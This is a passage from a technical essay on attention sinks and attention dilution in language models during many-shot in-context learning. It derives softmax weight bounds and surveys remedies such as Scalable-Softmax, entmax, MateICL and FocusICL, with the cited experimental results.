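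Gao and Gao tested whether the sink contributes to these failures. They took prompts without repeated labels and added to the final position a vector that normally signals a repeat. This lowered the heads' attention scores for the first token relative to the matching labels and raised the margin. Removing the vector only from the input to these heads' query vectors reduced its effect by a quarter to a third. This is a rare direct link between a sink and a particular in-context failure, although most of the effect did not depend on that input. The failure also depends on the model, since Qwen3-4B produced a label on only 10% of prompts without repeats, compared with 67% for Llama-3.2-3B.

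### Hiding the line breaks

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) hid different kinds of tokens from the test input, much as in the example at the start of this section. They used six classification tasks with four demonstrations each. The model first processed the whole prompt, and the test input could then attend to only some of the demonstration tokens. The labels, the instruction and the beginning-of-sequence token were always visible.

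Hiding the content words of the demonstrations lowered average accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The next table lists the losses from hiding template words (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), line breaks, and stopwords (punctuation and common words such as "the").

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Loss without template words | Loss without line breaks and stopwords | Loss without template words and line breaks |
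|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 22.8 |

(For the losses without template words, one caption in the paper describes the line breaks as hidden too. The text describes them as visible, which fits the much smaller losses.)

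Hiding template words and line breaks together did far more damage than the separate losses would suggest. In Llama 2 13B, the separate losses were 2.4 and 2.9 points, but the joint loss was 33.5. Template words and line breaks therefore seem able to replace each other, either because they hold much the same information or because both can act as sinks. Lost information is the more likely explanation for most of the damage, because the beginning-of-sequence token was still visible and heads could still put unneeded weight there as usual.

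Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence for summaries by comparing two prompts, one with the content words hidden from the test input and one with them deleted. The test input can't attend to the content words in either case, but after deletion the template words and line breaks can't gather information from them either. Accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower after deletion than after hiding in the four models compared. A no-op sink should work equally well in both cases. But deleting the content words also leaves strange text, which may explain part of the drop.

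Bai and colleagues also ran the hiding test on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, using three of the tasks. Average accuracy was 81% with the template words hidden and 86% with the stopwords hidden, but only 18% with both hidden. Either group was apparently enough for this model to do the tasks.

### Changing the separators

The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when someone edits the separators themselves.

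| Change | If line breaks are no-op sinks | If line breaks hold summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every line break with another separator | Little effect, provided that heads have another sink | All demonstrations lose influence if the new separator gathers less information |
| Drop the line break after one demonstration | Little effect, and no shift tied to that demonstration's label | That demonstration loses influence, and answers shift away from its label |
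| Use a different separator after each demonstration | Little effect while one good sink remains | Demonstrations with unfamiliar separators lose influence |

The predictions in the right-hand column assume that no other token can supply the same information. The results for template words suggest that this is often false, so removing the line breaks from a prompt may do little harm if its "Sentiment:" cues remain. Both accounts would then predict a small effect, and we could not tell which is right from accuracy alone.

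Bai and colleagues tested a version of the last row by replacing the template words "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings of letters. When the strings were the same in every demonstration, average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.3% in Llama 13B and from 81.6% to 68.2% in Llama 33B. When they differed between demonstrations, accuracy fell further, to 24.3% in the 13B model and 64.2% in the 33B model. So consistency matters, especially in the smaller model. This fits the idea that repeated template words gather information, but a changing template also makes it harder to recognise where an answer should come.

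All of these prompts kept their line breaks, so they do not test the table's predictions about them. The results were also measured by accuracy, which can miss a shift towards one label. If dropping the line break after the negative review made a model answer "positive" more often, it would get more of the positive test inputs right and more of the negative ones wrong, and its average accuracy might hardly change. A direct test would drop that line break, change nothing else, and count how many answers move from "negative" to "positive" and how many move the other way.

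## How softmax spreads attention over many demonstrations

A label that gets half of a head's attention weight in a prompt with three demonstrations will rarely get that much in a prompt with three hundred. How much its share can fall depends on the score spread, the gap between the head's highest and lowest attention scores.

Veličković and colleagues prove the basic result in a few lines. Suppose a head sees $n$ tokens and all their scores lie between $m$ and $M$, so the spread is at most $\delta = M - m$. The numerator of any attention weight is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator has $n$ terms that are each at least $e^m$. Therefore

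$$\alpha_j \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Swapping the two limits gives $\alpha_j \ge e^{-\delta}/n$, so every weight stays within a fixed factor of $1/n$ and approaches zero as the input grows.

The lemma requires limits on the scores that hold for inputs of any length. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary has such limits. It starts from finitely many token vectors, which fit inside a bounded region. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map that region to another bounded one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors, and these averages stay within the range of the vectors. Query and key vectors therefore have limits that don't depend on length, and so do the scores. The theorem doesn't cover ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers each score in proportion to the token's distance. Under ALiBi, scores fall without limit as distance grows, so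 nearby tokens can keep their weight.

To measure spreads in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B and 7B, two models from 2024, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread across heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one. With a spread of 5.8, $e^{\delta}$ is about 330, so the lemma gives no useful limit below 330 tokens. At 4,000 tokens it limits every weight to about 8%. But spreads varied widely between heads, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B. For a spread of 14.78, the limit only drops below one at about 2.6 million tokens. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) similarly notes that its own dilution bound is informative only when the context is far longer than the exponential of the largest possible spread.

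The averages also imply that a typical head in that test had no strong sink at the end of the file. A sink needs a spread of at least 9.7 to hold 80% of the weight among 4,000 tokens, so heads with strong sinks must have had spreads well above the average.

### The lead a token needs

A more concrete case is one relevant token whose score is higher than those of $N$ other tokens by a lead of $\Delta$, where the others all have the same score. Its weight is

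$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N}$$

A lead of 5.8 gives a weight of about 0.77 against 100 other tokens, 0.25 against 1,000 and 0.03 against 10,000. Rearranging the formula shows what it takes to prevent this:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \Delta - \log N$$

To keep $w$ constant, the lead has to grow like $\log N$. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raises the required lead by 2.3, so keeping a weight of 0.77 against 10,000 tokens requires a lead of 10.4.

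The two terms on the right also separate two reasons why a relevant token might lose weight in a long prompt. Either more tokens compete with it, or its lead shrinks, for example because the longer context has changed the query vector. To show dilution, one would therefore have to check that the lead stayed the same as well as measure a fall in attention weight. *SharpDraft* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the highest-scoring tokens in draft models, small models that propose text for a larger model to check.

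Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Attention became visibly more even across the items as the sets grew. Some of the errors may have another cause, since a wrong item is also more likely to get the highest score in a larger set.

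### Sharing weight between the test input, the demonstrations and the sink

In a many-shot prompt, the demonstrations compete with the test input as well as with each other. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, examined an argument by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning is formally equivalent to fine-tuning. That argument leaves out the softmax. Without it, the demonstrations simply add a term to the head's output, and the contribution of the test input stays the same however many there are. With the softmax restored, the output of a head is

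$$o = (1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{test}} + \lambda\,o_{\text{demo}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{D}{D+T}$$

Here $D$ is the sum of $e^{s}$ over all tokens in the demonstrations and $T$ is the same sum over the test input. The head would output $o_{\text{test}}$ if it attended only to the test input and $o_{\text{demo}}$ if it attended only to the demonstrations. Each new demonstration increases $D$ and therefore $\lambda$, which reduces the contribution of the test input.

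To include a sink with score $s_{\text{sink}}$ and weight $a$, we can split off its term as before:

$$o = a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\big[(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{test}} + \lambda\,o_{\text{demo}}\big], \qquad a = \frac{e^{s_{\text{sink}}}}{e^{s_{\text{sink}}}+T+D}$$

Adding demonstrations reduces $a$ and increases $\lambda$. For example, suppose the sink has a score of 5, the test input is one token with a score of 3, and each demonstration is one token with a score of 2.

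| Demonstrations | Sink | Test input | Each demonstration | All demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 8.3% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 100 | 16% | 2.2% | 0.81% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.27% | 0.10% | 98% |

Adding demonstrations reduces the weights of the sink, the test input and each existing demonstration by the same proportion, and the added demonstrations receive that weight. In a long prompt, the sink has little effect on the test input's weight. Removing the sink would raise that weight from 8.3% to 21% with 10 demonstrations, but only from 0.266% to 0.271% with 1,000. *LongGuard* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in six models that screen text for unsafe content. As the text around an unsafe passage grew, attention shifted from the passage to that text, not to the first token or the template.

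Real sinks often dominate at longer context lengths than the sink in the table does. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that when a fine-tuned model read a 4,096-token conversation, the sink still dominated and only 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context. This can happen if the sink's lead is large, because a sink with lead $\Delta$ falls to half the weight when about $e^{\Delta}$ other tokens compete with it. That is 20 tokens for a lead of 3 and about 10,000 for the earlier sink with a lead of 9.2. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) considers a sink that takes half the weight at both 4,000 and a million tokens. With ordinary softmax, its lead would have to grow by 5.5 between those lengths.

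### What should change in a longer prompt

Two consequences follow from these formulas. They are derivations, and they assume that scores stay the same as the prompt grows.

First, a head may start to write in a long prompt even if its sink keeps it switched off in a short one. With a no-op sink, the head in the table writes at 39% of full strength with 10 demonstrations and at 98% with 1,000. Most of what it then writes is an average over the demonstrations, which can push the answer in a predictable direction.

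Suppose that 60% of the demonstrations are positive film reviews and that the test input is a negative one. If a positive demonstration received all of the head's attention, it would push the answer towards "positive" by 1. A negative demonstration or the test input would push it towards "negative" by the same amount. With 10 demonstrations, the six positive and four negative ones together push towards "positive" by 0.06, and the test input pushes towards "negative" by 0.08, so the net push is slightly towards the correct answer. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, the demonstrations' push rises to 0.16 and the test input's falls to 0.02, so the net push is towards "positive". This error is always towards the more common label. The no-op sink only reduces the head's influence in short prompts and doesn't cause the reversal.

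Second, the contributions of demonstrations that agree still add up, as the labels did in the toy head. As the number of demonstrations grows from 10 to 1,000, the weight on each one falls by a factor of 31, but their combined weight rises from 30% to 98%. Dilution should therefore do less harm when the model can average over many labels than when only one demonstration contains the answer, as when a prompt defines a thousand made-up words and asks for the meaning of one. Dilution should also do harm when the answer depends on a detail of the test input, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning of a review.

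The single-item case resembles document retrieval. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* that the relevant document's share of one layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. But the prediction is weaker for a model with many heads. If a few heads score the right demonstration far enough above the rest, the model may still find it even when all the other heads average over the demonstrations.

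### Making the scores sharper

One family of remedies keeps softmax and enlarges the gaps between scores. Dividing every score by a temperature $\theta$ below 1 does this, since a lead of $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta/\theta$. Setting $\theta$ to zero would put all the weight on the highest score, but a head would then lose the right token completely whenever another token scored slightly higher. Veličković and colleagues instead proposed an adaptive temperature, which depends on how spread out the weights already are. They measure this with the entropy $H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$, which is zero when one token has all the weight and $\log n$ when the weights are equal. The temperature is

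$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}$$

The method applies this only where it sharpens the head, so $\theta$ never exceeds 1. An even split over about 20 tokens has an entropy of 3. At that entropy, $\theta$ is 0.44 and every gap grows by a factor of 2.25.

Veličković and colleagues fitted the curve to their single-head model, using inputs for which the largest item did not have the highest score. The curve raised the model's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The same curve did not work well in Gemma 2B without further training, partly because numbers in the test problems often span several tokens and the curve concentrates attention on one. When they fine-tuned Gemma with the adaptive temperature, it did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They call the method ad hoc and stress that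 their theorem still applies to it. As long as $\theta$ stays above some positive minimum, the lemma holds with $\delta/\theta$ in place of $\delta$.

Escaping the lemma takes a sharpening factor that grows with length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies each score by $c \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can see and $c$ is a number that each head learns:

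$$\alpha_j = \frac{n^{c s_j}}{\sum_m n^{c s_m}} = \frac{e^{(c\log n)\,s_j}}{\sum_m e^{(c\log n)\,s_m}}$$

A token's lead now grows as fast as the formula for $w$ requires. If one token's score exceeds every other score by more than $1/c$, its weight approaches one as the input grows. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than $1/c$, every weight approaches zero, as with ordinary softmax. The next table compares the two functions for $c = 0.168$, where the threshold $1/c$ is about 6. Each row gives the weight of one token against 100, 1,000 and 10,000 others that all have the same score as each other.

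| Lead | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17%, 2.0%, 0.2% | 9%, 3.1%, 1.0% |
| 5.8 | 77%, 25%, 3% | 47%, 46%, 44% |
| 7 | 92%, 52%, 10% | 69%, 77%, 83% |

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a model of 162 million parameters with a separate learnable multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start predicted text better than ordinary ones at up to about ten times the training length. Replacing softmax in an already trained model, with $c = 0.168$ in every head, also improved predictions at long lengths but worsened them in short contexts. Switching to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of training worked almost as well as using it throughout.

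Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that $\log n$ is the critical factor in a simplified model. With less, all tokens collapse towards the same direction, and with more, each token attends only to itself. But Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest, including that token itself. The critical factor is

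$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

If the multiplier is much smaller than $\Lambda$, softmax can't separate the top tokens, and if it is much larger, one token gets nearly all the attention. When all the other tokens sit at the same distance $\Delta$ below the top, $\Lambda$ is $\log n/\Delta$, which gives the logarithmic rule.

Scaling attention scores by prompt length alone may not work for demonstrations, because they share a format and several may resemble the right one. A thousand tokens that score 5.8 below the right one need a scaling factor of about 1.2, while a hundred near-copies that score 0.5 below it need about 9. The factor therefore depends on how close the competing scores are, which prompt length doesn't measure.

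Hayase and Karakida also tested the rule in trained models, using multipliers proportional to $(\log n)^{\xi}$. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts longer than its training length best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5. In a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a free multiplier for each length, the best fit was $\xi$ between 0.4 and 0.5. These tests measure different things, so neither result is a general replacement for $\xi = 1$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise derives the critical factor from how many key vectors lie very close to the query vector, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that each head needs its own scaling.

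Scaling the scores with length also increases the sink's share of attention. In the worked example with a sink score of 5, setting $c$ to 0.43 gives the sink 66%, 78% and 88% of the weight with 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. Under ordinary softmax, its share fell from 61% to 2% over the same range. The head therefore stays mostly switched off in long prompts, which removes the first of the two consequences above. The test input's share of the non-sink weight still falls, but more slowly, from 23% to 1.9% rather than from 21% to 0.27% under ordinary softmax. It falls because the test input's score is only 1 higher than the demonstrations' scores, well below the threshold of 2.3.

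This also helps to explain why, in the retrieval model of Gollapudi and colleagues, multiplying scores by $\log N$ helped but adding a length-dependent sink barely did. A no-op sink can't change the relative weights of the documents.

### Giving most tokens no weight at all

Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so even thousands of irrelevant tokens with tiny weights can add up. A function called entmax can set weights to exactly zero:

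$$\alpha_j = \big[\max\big(0,\ (p-1)\,s_j - \tau\big)\big]^{\frac{1}{p-1}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights add up to one. The parameter $p$, usually written as $\alpha$, is greater than 1, and the function approaches softmax as $p$ approaches 1. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues prove that adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged, which is impossible with softmax. They also show that attention stays concentrated if the number of tokens with non-zero weight grows more slowly than the input length, for instance as its square root.

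Under this formula, the top token takes all the weight once its lead reaches $1/(p-1)$, however many tokens there are. For $p = 1.5$ that lead is 2. In the worked example, the sink leads the test input by exactly 2, so it would take all the weight and the head would write nothing, whether there were 10 demonstrations or 1,000. Without the sink, the test input would keep 52%, 34% and 28% of the weight at the three lengths, and never less than 25% with any number of demonstrations. The demonstrations would share the rest equally because they all have the same score, and entmax, like softmax, gives equal weight to tokens with equal scores.

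A fixed $p$ may also discard tokens needed for the prediction. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by $b_0 + b_1(\log n)^{g}$ before applying entmax. They set $b_0$ to 1, while $b_1$ and $g$ depend on the head and the current token. The exponent $g$ can be negative, which makes attention less sharp as the input grows. When they let each head in a language model learn its own multiplier for every position, a plain logarithm was a poor fit to the learned multipliers of many heads.

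Top-k attention, a simpler approach, keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets the others to minus infinity and applies softmax to what remains. The largest weight is then at least $1/k$ at any length. With $k = 32$, a token with a lead of 5.8 always gets at least 91%. This works only if there are at most $k$ relevant tokens and all of them are among the top $k$. A head that averages over labels could use at most 32 of a thousand demonstrations, assuming one token per demonstration. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) reports that top-k models often learned faster than models with full attention on formal-language tasks. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to nearby tokens, brought no such benefit.

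Vasylenko and colleagues compared these functions on associative recall, where a model must find the values that belong to given keys. The task resembles a prompt whose answer is in a single demonstration. They trained small four-layer models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Attention function | Accuracy at 256 tokens (%) | At 4,096 (%) | At 65,536 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
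| Softmax | 100.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.9 | 98.3 | 26.7 |
| Entmax, $p = 1.5$ | 100.0 | 92.7 | 9.3 |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100.0 | 99.6 | 95.3 |
| Top-k, $k = 32$ | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Softmax still performed well at up to 64 times the training length, so dilution did not cause errors as soon as the input got longer. Fixed entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 tokens, so zero weights alone are not enough. The top-k heads kept at least half of the tokens during training but only one in eight at 256 tokens, and they may never have learned to rank tokens well enough for such a cut. On a copying task at 64 times the training length, Scalable-Softmax scored highest at 95.8%, followed by entmax with learned scaling at 86.6% and softmax at 85.5%.

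Large models usually select whole blocks of text, because finding the top tokens exactly would require computing every score. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *DashAttention* that selecting blocks can bring dilution back. Several existing methods average the softmax weights of a group of heads before choosing the top blocks, and those averages flatten as the input grows. DashAttention uses entmax to choose the blocks, so their number can vary, and then applies softmax inside them.

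Huang and colleagues adapted models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to texts of 16,000 tokens and compared full attention with DashAttention, which skipped about three quarters of the text. On the in-context learning part of a long-context benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 with DashAttention and 56.0 with full attention. A method that always selects a fixed number of blocks scored 63.6. On recall, DashAttention scored 88.3 and full attention 98.3. The smaller models also did better on in-context learning and worse on recall with DashAttention. If dilution were the main problem at this length, recall should have gained the most, because it depends on finding one item among many. The block selection probably missed some items, while full attention could still find nearly all of them.

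## Whether dilution explains many-shot failures

Every attention head whose scores have a limited spread dilutes its attention as a prompt grows, but extra demonstrations also add information. Whether dilution causes errors in practice depends on which effect is larger, and studies of many-shot prompts disagree about that.

### How often more demonstrations hurt

Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy on classification tasks with many possible labels kept rising with hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations. On Banking-77, a set of messages from bank customers with 77 possible labels, they also let each demonstration attend only to others in its own block, while the test input could still attend to all of them. With moderately large blocks, accuracy was close to that with full attention, so most of the gain came from letting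 the test input attend to more demonstrations rather than from attention between demonstrations. Heads at the test input had to divide their weight among all the demonstrations in both cases, so any dilution there reduced accuracy by less than the extra demonstrations increased it.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yuan and colleagues counted six of its eleven tasks on which the best number of demonstrations was below the largest number tested. A plateau in accuracy could produce a similar count even if extra demonstrations did no harm. If the three largest numbers tested were equally good, random variation would put the best result below the maximum in two tasks out of three, or about seven out of eleven.

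Using too many demonstrations lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. They tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, first with as many demonstrations as their hardware allowed (around 100 in some cases), then with the number that had worked best on separate validation examples. The change raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 52.0% in the weakest model, from 59.2% to 59.9% in the next and from 81.1% to 82.5% in Llama 3 8B. The largest gain was on school maths problems, where Llama 3 8B went from 66.6% to 71.2%.

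Just a few demonstrations can also lower accuracy in newer models. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 8B on five tasks, using prompts with either three worked solutions or only a request to reason step by step. The solutions raised accuracy in seven of the fifteen model-task combinations and lowered it in eight. The paper also cites *More Is Not Always Better?* (Xiaoqing Zhang and others, 2025), in which accuracy improved with a few demonstrations and declined with many.

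### Answering the wrong problem

The largest drop in that study was Ministral's on competition maths problems. It got 87.5% right without demonstrations and 68.1% with three randomly chosen solutions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the random solutions with ones to similar problems, leaving out any problem that the model always solved, accuracy fell to 26.5%.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Responses that gave a demonstration's answer (%) |
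|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One similar | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three similar | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations: long prompts may impair reasoning, and demonstrations may distract the model from the target problem. The similar solutions were much longer than the random ones because they were for harder problems, and cutting them from three to one restored both the prompt length and the accuracy.

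The figures suggest that distraction is the main cause. If every response that gave a demonstration's answer was wrong, accuracy among the remaining responses was about 80% with three random solutions and 74% with three similar ones. Reasoning on the right problem therefore got only slightly worse, while the share of responses that gave a demonstration's answer rose by 49 points. This split is approximate, because a correct answer can match a demonstration's answer by coincidence.

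The direction of this error is partly predictable, since the wrong answer is usually one already in the prompt. Dilution could produce the error if the long solutions took so much weight from the test input that the model could no longer identify which problem to solve. But the study did not measure attention weights. It also used only three demonstrations, far fewer than a many-shot prompt contains, and the effect depends on the model. In Gemma, the three random solutions raised accuracy on the same problems from 67.7% to 77.9%, and the three similar ones raised it to 74.1%.

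### Longer prompts with no new information

Yuan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of lost attention by adding blank spaces to the prompt. They gave LongChat 7B, a model for long prompts, 100 demonstrations of counting the letter A among five candidates, with spaces at the end of each demonstration. As they added more spaces, the average attention weight on the tokens of the test input fell, and so did accuracy. Blank spaces carry no information about the task, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the lost attention caused the errors.

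The experiment doesn't separate the dilution of attention from other effects of padding. Extra spaces lengthen the prompt, move the demonstrations further from the test input and put an unfamiliar gap after every answer. Any of these might impair the model's performance. One useful control would leave the spaces in place but mask them from attention. The prompt would have the same length and positions, but the spaces would get no weight in the softmax.

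The lower weight on the test input is also ambiguous. Blank spaces could serve as no-op sinks, which would weaken each head's output without changing the balance between the test input and the demonstrations. One would have to measure the ratio of their weights to show that the demonstrations had gained weight relative to the test input.

Zhang and colleagues ran a different padding test to separate the effect of prompt length from that of demonstration quality. They wrote close paraphrases of maths problems, keeping the solution essentially the same, which gave them 318 pairs. Accuracy was much higher with the solved paraphrase as the only demonstration than with unrelated demonstrations or none. They then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the solved paraphrase or by adding unrelated demonstrations. In both cases, accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the level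 without any demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone can push performance below the baseline. Their result shows that poor demonstrations aren't necessary for this drop, since every token added in the first condition came from an ideal demonstration. Dilution could still contribute, because each copy also adds terms to the softmax. The copies have the same content, so their combined weight should grow with their number, and the model shouldn't lose the solution. But the test input appears only once, so it should lose weight. Repetition may also make the model more likely to produce another copy, an effect that has little to do with length.

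### Changing the weights at a fixed length

A stronger test keeps the prompt unchanged and varies only the weight given to the test input. *MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) did this for prompts split into several windows. The model processes each window of demonstrations separately, and the test input then attends to all of them. This method, called Parallel Context Windows, allows more demonstrations than the model's context would normally fit.

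MateICL multiplies the attention weights on the test input by a factor $b$ and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. With $T$ and $D$ as the sums of $e^s$ over the test input and the demonstrations, as before, a head's output becomes

$$o = \frac{bT\,o_{\text{test}} + D\,o_{\text{demo}}}{bT + D}$$

This is the same as adding $\log b$ to every attention score in the test input. The factor $b$ is 2 for up to three windows, 4 for six windows and 5 for nine. Ahmed and colleagues compared the results with and without this factor on seven classification tasks, including TREC, in which the model sorts questions into six types and each window holds 69 demonstrations. The next table gives their results for LLaMA 7B.

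| Windows | Average accuracy, ordinary weights (%) | Average accuracy, raised weights (%) | TREC, ordinary weights (%) | TREC, raised weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7 | – | 83.4 | – |
| 3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| 6 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 55.1 | 90.6 |
| 9 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 41.2 | 90.7 |

With nine windows, raising the attention weights on the test input more than doubled accuracy on TREC. Both versions used the same number of demonstrations, the same windows and the same positions, so length alone cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that too little attention to the test input can cause many-shot errors. But even with the higher weights, the extra demonstrations helped little, raising average accuracy from 82.1% with three windows to 83.0% with nine.

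The correction may also have fixed a problem caused by the windows. Every window reuses the same position numbers and has its own first token, so nine windows may contain nine copies of the usual sink. More weight on the test input would offset the attention to those copies as well as to the demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues also processed demonstrations in separate blocks, but their models did not collapse in this way, which suggests that the layout matters.

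FocusICL, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, turns out to work in a similar way. It splits the demonstrations into $K$ batches, computes attention over each batch together with the test input, and combines the results in proportion to each batch's sum of $e^s$. If $D_k$ is the sum over the demonstrations in batch $k$ and $o_k$ is the output from those demonstrations alone, the combined output is

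$$o = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(T\,o_{\text{test}} + D_k\,o_k\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(T + D_k\right)} = \frac{KT\,o_{\text{test}} + D\,o_{\text{demo}}}{KT + D}$$

The test input counts once in every batch, so its weight relative to the demonstrations rises by a factor of $K$. (This assumes the scores stay the same, although FocusICL also changes the position numbers.) A second step gives zero weight to the demonstration tokens with the lowest scores. The complete method raised average accuracy across the three models by 3.3 points, 1.3 from removing low-scoring tokens and 2.0 from the batches. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt shifted steadily as demonstrations accumulated, but not under FocusICL. This shift could be a sign of lost attention, but learning from the demonstrations should also change the model's state.

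If dilution were the whole problem, restoring the test input's original share of the weight should work best. Ahmed and colleagues provide a rough check by comparing their method, MateICL, with structured prompting, an earlier method that multiplies the test input's weight by the number of windows. This would cancel the growth in $D$ if all windows had similar scores. On six classification tasks, BLOOM 7B scored 71.9% with a single window. With 18 windows, it scored 76.5% with structured prompting and 79.2% with MateICL, which uses a factor of 8 instead of 18. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the larger factor makes the model neglect the demonstrations.

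The gains from MateICL were much smaller in newer models. In tests with windows of 4,096 tokens, it raised average accuracy on the classification tasks from 84.9% to 86.3% in Llama 3 8B and from 86.0% to 86.3% in Qwen2 7B. In LongChat 7B, an older model, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 86.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer models' training on instructions, which may make them less dependent on demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues also ran their padding test on LongChat, so part of the evidence for dilution comes from a model that is unusually prone to this problem.

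### Finding one document among ten thousand

Gollapudi and colleagues measured attention and errors together in a retrieval task. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, then produce the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. The codes were random, so they revealed nothing about a document's content or position. Training collections had 256 documents, and test collections had up to 10,000.

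The design avoids some of the confounds in the padding tests. The model processed each document separately, restarted the position numbering for each one, and always placed the question at the same position number. Adding documents therefore did not change the position encoding or let the documents affect one another. But adding documents did make the task harder, because a larger collection contained more documents that resembled the right one.

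To allow for that, Gollapudi and colleagues trained an ordinary search model on the same data. It turns each text into a single vector and compares the question with one document at a time, so the documents do not share a softmax during search. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash without extra training. The table shows how often each system found the right document for questions from MS MARCO, a set of web searches. The last two columns describe the output of attention layer 19 in the fine-tuned model, just before it produced the code.

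| Documents | Fine-tuned model (%) | Search model (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Relevant document's share of output | Size of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 0.19 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 0.06 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.01 | 30.3 |

The relevant document's share of the layer's output is the length of the vector it contributed divided by the length of the whole output. This share fell almost to zero while the output shrank by only 36%, so the output came almost entirely from the wrong documents. The same happened in a second, smaller model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained in the same way.

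Sinks do not explain this replacement. Each document began with the same token, and this token took much of the weight in many heads. Its share of the output rose only from 0.21 to 0.35, while that of the content of irrelevant documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87. (The shares can add up to more than one because the vectors point in different directions.)

Only the decline beyond the search model's needs a special explanation. The two systems did equally well up to 1,000 documents, so the first 20 points of lost accuracy probably reflect the harder task. A gap then opened between them, reaching 20 points at 5,000 and 10,000 documents. Gemini stayed within about 4 points of the search model at every size, so its results show little sign of this extra failure, although Gollapudi and colleagues cite its decline as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model.

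### How much of the loss is dilution

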